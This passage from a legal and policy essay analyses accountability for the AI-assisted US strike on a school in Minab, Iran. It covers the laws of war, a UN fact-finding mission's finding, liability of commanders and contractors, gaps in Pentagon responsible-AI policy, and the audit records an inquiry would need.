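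What is "feasible" depends on time, resources and circumstances. Orenstein finds it hard to reconcile this standard with the use of years-old intelligence on a fixed site when public satellite images showed its civilian use. AI weakens the excuse that there was too little time. If software can compare two images of a building in a minute, a staff that used software to prepare 1,000 targets needs to explain why it did not also use software to check them.

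Senior commanders can feasibly do more than their subordinates. For example, the people who choose a war's starting date can delay it by three days, which a targeting officer may be unable to do. Kumar cites commentators who argue that the duty to gather information can therefore extend to the highest levels of command.

Finally, the law judges commanders by the information available to them when they decided. For example, the German general Lothar Rendulic devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. An American tribunal acquitted him on that charge because his belief was honest and reasonable in the circumstances.

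"Available" is hard to define for decision support. The analyst's 2019 note about the Minab site was available to the US military as an institution, but perhaps not to anyone who approved the strike. If the word covers only what appeared on a commander's screen, the commander escapes blame for information missing because of a badly connected database. Reading the word together with the duty to verify avoids this, because the commander must also make feasible efforts to find out what the screen leaves out.

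### Neutral and merchant ships

Under Article 49 of the protocol, these rules apply fully to attacks from the sea against objects on land. An attacker therefore has the same legal duties toward a school whether it fires from a warship or any other platform.

A separate body of law, mostly custom, governs attacks on ships at sea. Navies use the San Remo Manual, a 1994 restatement of that law by lawyers and naval officers, as a guide, though it is not a treaty. Under the manual, a neutral merchant ship is protected unless it forfeits that protection, for example by taking part in hostilities for the enemy or resisting a search after a warning. Even an enemy merchant ship is not a lawful target merely because of its flag. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) reports that Iranian forces appear to have deliberately attacked at least two commercial ships in and around the Strait of Hormuz on March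 11, which would be a war crime.

A ship's protection can depend on what it is doing now, so a planning aid needs recent observations as well as a registry entry. It also needs a safe default for unidentified contacts. The Vincennes's standing label, "unknown, assumed enemy," can be a sensible warning to a watch team, but it is not a legal ground for attack. Software that treats the label as an identification reverses the legal presumption of civilian status.

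### The UN finding and the American reply

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which the UN Human Rights Council created in 2022, published its conclusions on Minab on September 17, 2026. The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had struck the school in an indiscriminate attack, and that this was a war crime. The mission reached a similar conclusion about a strike that hit Lamerd the same day, for which US Central Command denies responsibility.

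In law, "indiscriminate" covers any attack that is not directed at a specific military objective, so it can apply even when a missile hits exactly the building its operators chose. Here, the mission also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

According to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*, the mission relied on visible signs that the site was a school. It argued that the United States was reckless, not merely negligent, in failing to update the record and confirm the target, because it knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object.

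The step from negligence to recklessness is the weakest part of this reasoning. The visible signs show that American officers should have known about the school, but recklessness requires that someone was aware of the risk and went ahead anyway. CNN's report that commanders overrode warnings about old intelligence could be evidence of that awareness, but the warnings apparently concerned the age of many records, not the use of this building.

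Suppose commanders approve 100 sites with such warnings, and each site independently has a 1 percent chance of having become civilian. The risk at any one site looks small, but there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of the 100 is civilian. The case that the commanders were reckless is much stronger if a court judges the decision to approve the whole batch than if it judges each strike separately. AI makes batch approval more common, so courts and military lawyers will probably have to settle which approach to use.

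The mission's standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe," is lower than a criminal court's. The mission interviewed 73 people for the whole report, which also covered Iran's crackdown on protesters. Shalev (2026), in the newsletter piece *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, so it may have had no American evidence about who knew what. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, argues that the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) criticizes the mission's legal reasoning.

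American officials have mostly denied intent. President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike and said in June that nobody had attacked the school on purpose. After the UN report, the Pentagon said its investigation was continuing, and a White House spokeswoman said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department dismissed the findings because the administration had withdrawn from the Human Rights Council. These statements do not address the charge of recklessness, which does not require intent to hit a school.

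A better American reply is in the Pentagon's Law of War Manual. According to Kumar, the manual does not treat mistakes or poor military judgment in themselves as violations of the duty to take precautions. The US military also generally takes "willfully" to mean deliberately, so reckless conduct would not be enough for a war crime. More than 100 US-based experts on international law concluded in April that the strike probably violated the law of war and could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless. The legal dispute therefore depends partly on whether "willfully" includes recklessness and partly on facts that only the Pentagon has.

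### State, officers and company

| Kind of liability | Who answers | What a claimant or prosecutor must show |
|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The United States | Its forces broke an international rule. No individual has to be guilty of a crime |
| War crime | An individual | A serious violation, committed intentionally or, on a wider view, recklessly |
| Command responsibility | A superior | Subordinates committed a crime that the superior knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish |
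| Dereliction of duty | A member of the US armed forces | The person knew or should have known of a duty and willfully or negligently failed to perform it |
| Contractor liability | A company | It broke its contract, or its product had a fault for which courts allow a claim |

State responsibility fits the Minab case best. A government must investigate credible allegations that it violated the law of war, and if it did, it owes full reparation, including compensation. The Pentagon's inquiry, under Army Regulation 15-6, establishes facts and makes recommendations. Kumar argues that such an inquiry cannot by itself meet the duties to compensate and, where appropriate, prosecute.

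The United States has often paid victims without admitting wrongdoing. In 1996 it settled Iran's case at the International Court of Justice by agreeing to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655. Iran would find it harder to bring a similar case over Minab, because the United States has since withdrawn from a 1955 treaty that Iran had relied on.

Whether a commander is guilty of a war crime depends largely on the mental state the law requires. Orenstein applies the International Criminal Court's treaty, the Rome Statute, which generally requires intent and knowledge. He thinks a mistake caused by an old database falls well short of that standard. Kumar cites a 2003 ruling by the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts willfully. The choice between these standards could decide a case against a commander who ignored a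 warning. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court, so a prosecution there would also face a jurisdictional obstacle.

Orenstein also doubts that command responsibility applies, because he takes it to require that a commander knew of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it. That is the Rome Statute's test for civilian superiors, whereas military commanders can be responsible if they should have known. Even under this lower standard, a commander may not be responsible for the strike at Minab, because subordinates must have committed a crime, and they committed none if they all made honest mistakes.

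Orenstein considers dereliction of duty the most realistic charge under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the American armed forces. Under Article 92, a prosecutor would have to show that a specific person had a duty and failed to perform it, but not that the person intended to hit a school. The code does not define specific war crimes, so a prosecutor seeking a more serious charge would have to adapt offenses such as murder or involuntary manslaughter to a targeting decision.

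Past cases suggest that even dereliction charges are unlikely. After American forces repeatedly struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military found that some personnel had failed to follow the rules of engagement and the law of war. It imposed minimal discipline and said the strikes were not war crimes because they were unintentional.

Companies have even less to fear from victims' lawsuits. Relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that had helped build Aegis, but a federal appeals court in California rejected their claims in 1992. The court reasoned that the law shielded wartime combat activities from such claims, including those against the weapons' suppliers. That decision does not settle a case about planning software, but a company in Palantir's position probably has more to fear from its contract than from a lawsuit by the families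 in Minab. Even then, if the contract did not require a check for old data, the government would find it hard to fault the company for not providing one.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap." People are normally responsible for a machine if they can control it and foresee what it will do. If the machine learns behavior that nobody could predict, it seems unfair to blame its maker or its user, and punishing the machine makes no sense.

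Decision support adds a second version of the argument, in which using the machine spreads responsibility among people until nobody has enough of it to answer for the strike. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* objects to separating "human error" from the AI systems used in targeting, because those systems influence how people process intelligence and make decisions. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI carried faulty intelligence into decisions faster and left less opportunity to verify it.

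A commander who approves a strike is answerable for it, whatever tools the staff used. Pentagon strategy documents leave decisions to military leaders and authorized personnel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Orenstein says that nobody can delegate legal responsibility for verification to an algorithm. Holding commanders answerable is a good rule, and abandoning it would give them a reason to prefer tools they do not understand.

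Both arguments look different when applied to the people in the Minab chain.

| Person | What they knew or could have known | What they could have done | Likely liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | The site had changed by 2019 | Report it, which the analyst did, in an unconnected tool | Probably none |
| Database owner | The entry was old and recent images were available | Correct or suspend the entry | Discipline, if a particular person had that duty |
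| Vendor | Which checks the software performed | Tell users about missing checks, or add them | Contractual, if it had promised them |
| Staff officer | The age of the record, if the system displayed it | Request vetting or a new image | Dereliction, if verification was that officer's duty |
| Lawyer | The file's description of an IRGC building | Ask for its date and source | Little, unless the lawyer ignored a visible warning |
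| Commander | Much of the intelligence was old, if the warnings arrived | Delay or refuse the strike | Dereliction, or a war crime if the commander was reckless and a court accepts that standard |

Matthias's version of the responsibility gap barely applies, because the public evidence does not suggest that a machine behaved unpredictably. The record was wrong for ordinary reasons, and people could have foreseen that an old record might be wrong.

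The second version is more convincing. Criminal law usually requires that one person had both the crucial knowledge and the power to stop the strike. Here the analyst had the knowledge but couldn't stop the strike, and the commander, who could, may not have had that knowledge. A commander can therefore be "fully answerable" in doctrine and still face no penalty.

This gap comes mostly from how the military divides its work, so the military can narrow it. The signed check of old records that might have saved the school would also help here, if a rule made a named officer responsible for it. If that officer signed without checking, a prosecutor could point to a specific person who had failed in a specific duty. The officer would need enough time, staff and access to images to do the check, or the rule would only determine in advance who gets blamed.

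Matthias's argument becomes stronger if a language model drafts the options. Suppose the model omits a caveat from a summary after handling similar caveats correctly in thousands of tests. The staff officer may have had no good reason to suspect an omission. If the tests were sound and the original text was too long to read in the time available, this could be an accident for which nobody deserves punishment. The state would still owe reparation. If nobody had tested the model on such summaries, responsibility would fall mainly on the official who approved its use.

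### Rules for decision support

The Pentagon's best-known policy in this area, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomy in weapons. Its 2023 version requires that these weapons be designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It also requires realistic testing and, for many autonomous weapons, review by senior officials before development and again before fielding.

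The directive covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Semi-autonomous weapons can include software that identifies possible targets and ranks them for the operator. A separate planning system can do the same for many weapons at once, but the directive does not cover it merely because its recommendations lead to strikes. A system like Maven therefore stays outside the special review if a human approves each strike, even if the approval takes a few seconds.

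Other policies do apply to decision support, but they are weaker. A 2021 Pentagon memo set out six tenets for responsible AI, which include oversight, verification and monitoring. On October 14, 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on how the Pentagon was carrying them out. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, says that the document is only a memo, not a department instruction. Ignoring the memo would probably be a weaker basis for a dereliction charge than ignoring an order.

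The GAO surveyed officials on 10 of more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, so they could not promise that anyone would notice when it started to fail. Ten projects are too few to represent the department, and some were at an early stage.

The Pentagon office that is supposed to help has little capacity. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled 3 of 10 positions by February, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. A working council that coordinates responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no charter. The GAO recommended that the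 Pentagon write a charter and address the staffing shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, although officials had told the GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganization.

Seven more employees could write tests, train users and help other offices interpret the rules, which is where the GAO found problems, though they could not examine every recommendation from a system with more than 100,000 users. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI. That is mostly right for target verification, since a missile that hits a school does not damage the enemy's navy. But responsibility and effectiveness can still conflict when checking a target means losing the chance to surprise the enemy.

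Congress could turn some of these policies into law through the annual defense authorization act. More than 120 Democratic members have asked in a letter whether the Pentagon will investigate Minab as a possible war crime, but the Pentagon does not have to answer. A statute is stronger, but it still needs staff to carry it out. Congress wrote a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence into law, and the Pentagon later cut most of its civilian-harm staff. A useful provision would therefore have to specify who performs a check and forbid the strike if nobody has performed it, with a narrow exception for emergencies.

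International rules have a similar gap. States have debated autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, but a program that only recommends a target falls outside the main subject of those talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a guardian of the Geneva Conventions, has called since 2021 for binding limits on autonomous weapons. For decision support, it emphasizes that software should assist human judgment and that people must make the legal assessments.

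A political declaration that the United States launched in 2023 covers decision-support systems. It calls for training that reduces automation bias and for documentation that defense personnel can audit. The declaration is not legally binding, but it could be useful in judging the Minab strike because it shows that the US government had recognized both problems more than two years earlier.

### The records an inquiry would need

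The Aegis tapes showed investigators of the Vincennes shootdown that the airliner had not dived, although several witnesses were confident that it had. Decision-support systems need an equivalent record, particularly if the US military still cannot tell which strikes used AI.

| Record | What it would settle in a case like Minab |
|---|---|
| Data version: a copy of the target entry as it stood, with the dates of its sources | Whether the person who approved the site could see how old the intelligence was |
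| Model version, with its settings and instructions | Whether a language model ranked the site, and whether it does so again in a test |
| Options shown, including their order and any that the software removed | Whether the staff had a real alternative |
| Warnings, with the name of anyone who dismissed them | Whether a warning was lost between systems or a commander overrode it |
| Time spent on each target by each reviewer | Whether a review was long enough to include a proper check |
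| Reasons for approval | What the commander believed, and on what evidence |

The system has to save a copy of the target entry at the moment of approval, not just a link to it, because someone may correct the entry after the strike. It should also save the model's output, since a language model may give a different answer when investigators run it again.

Some of these records are easy to misread. An officer may leave a file open for ten minutes but read it for only one, and a short review may be adequate if another officer checked the site that morning. Investigators would have to compare the times with the images and documents that each reviewer opened. Officers may also write defensively if they expect a prosecutor to read their notes. This is a real drawback, but the notes would still be better evidence than memories collected months later.

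The records should go automatically to an office outside the command that carried out the strike. They will often have to stay secret because they can reveal intelligence sources, but inspectors and members of Congress with clearance could examine them. The military could then publish the findings without releasing the records themselves.

Writing a reason for each approval would take little time. At one minute per target, 1,000 targets would need about 17 hours of work, which a group of officers could share. They should write the reasons themselves, before the strike. A language model could produce 1,000 plausible reasons in minutes, but they would not be evidence of what the commander thought.
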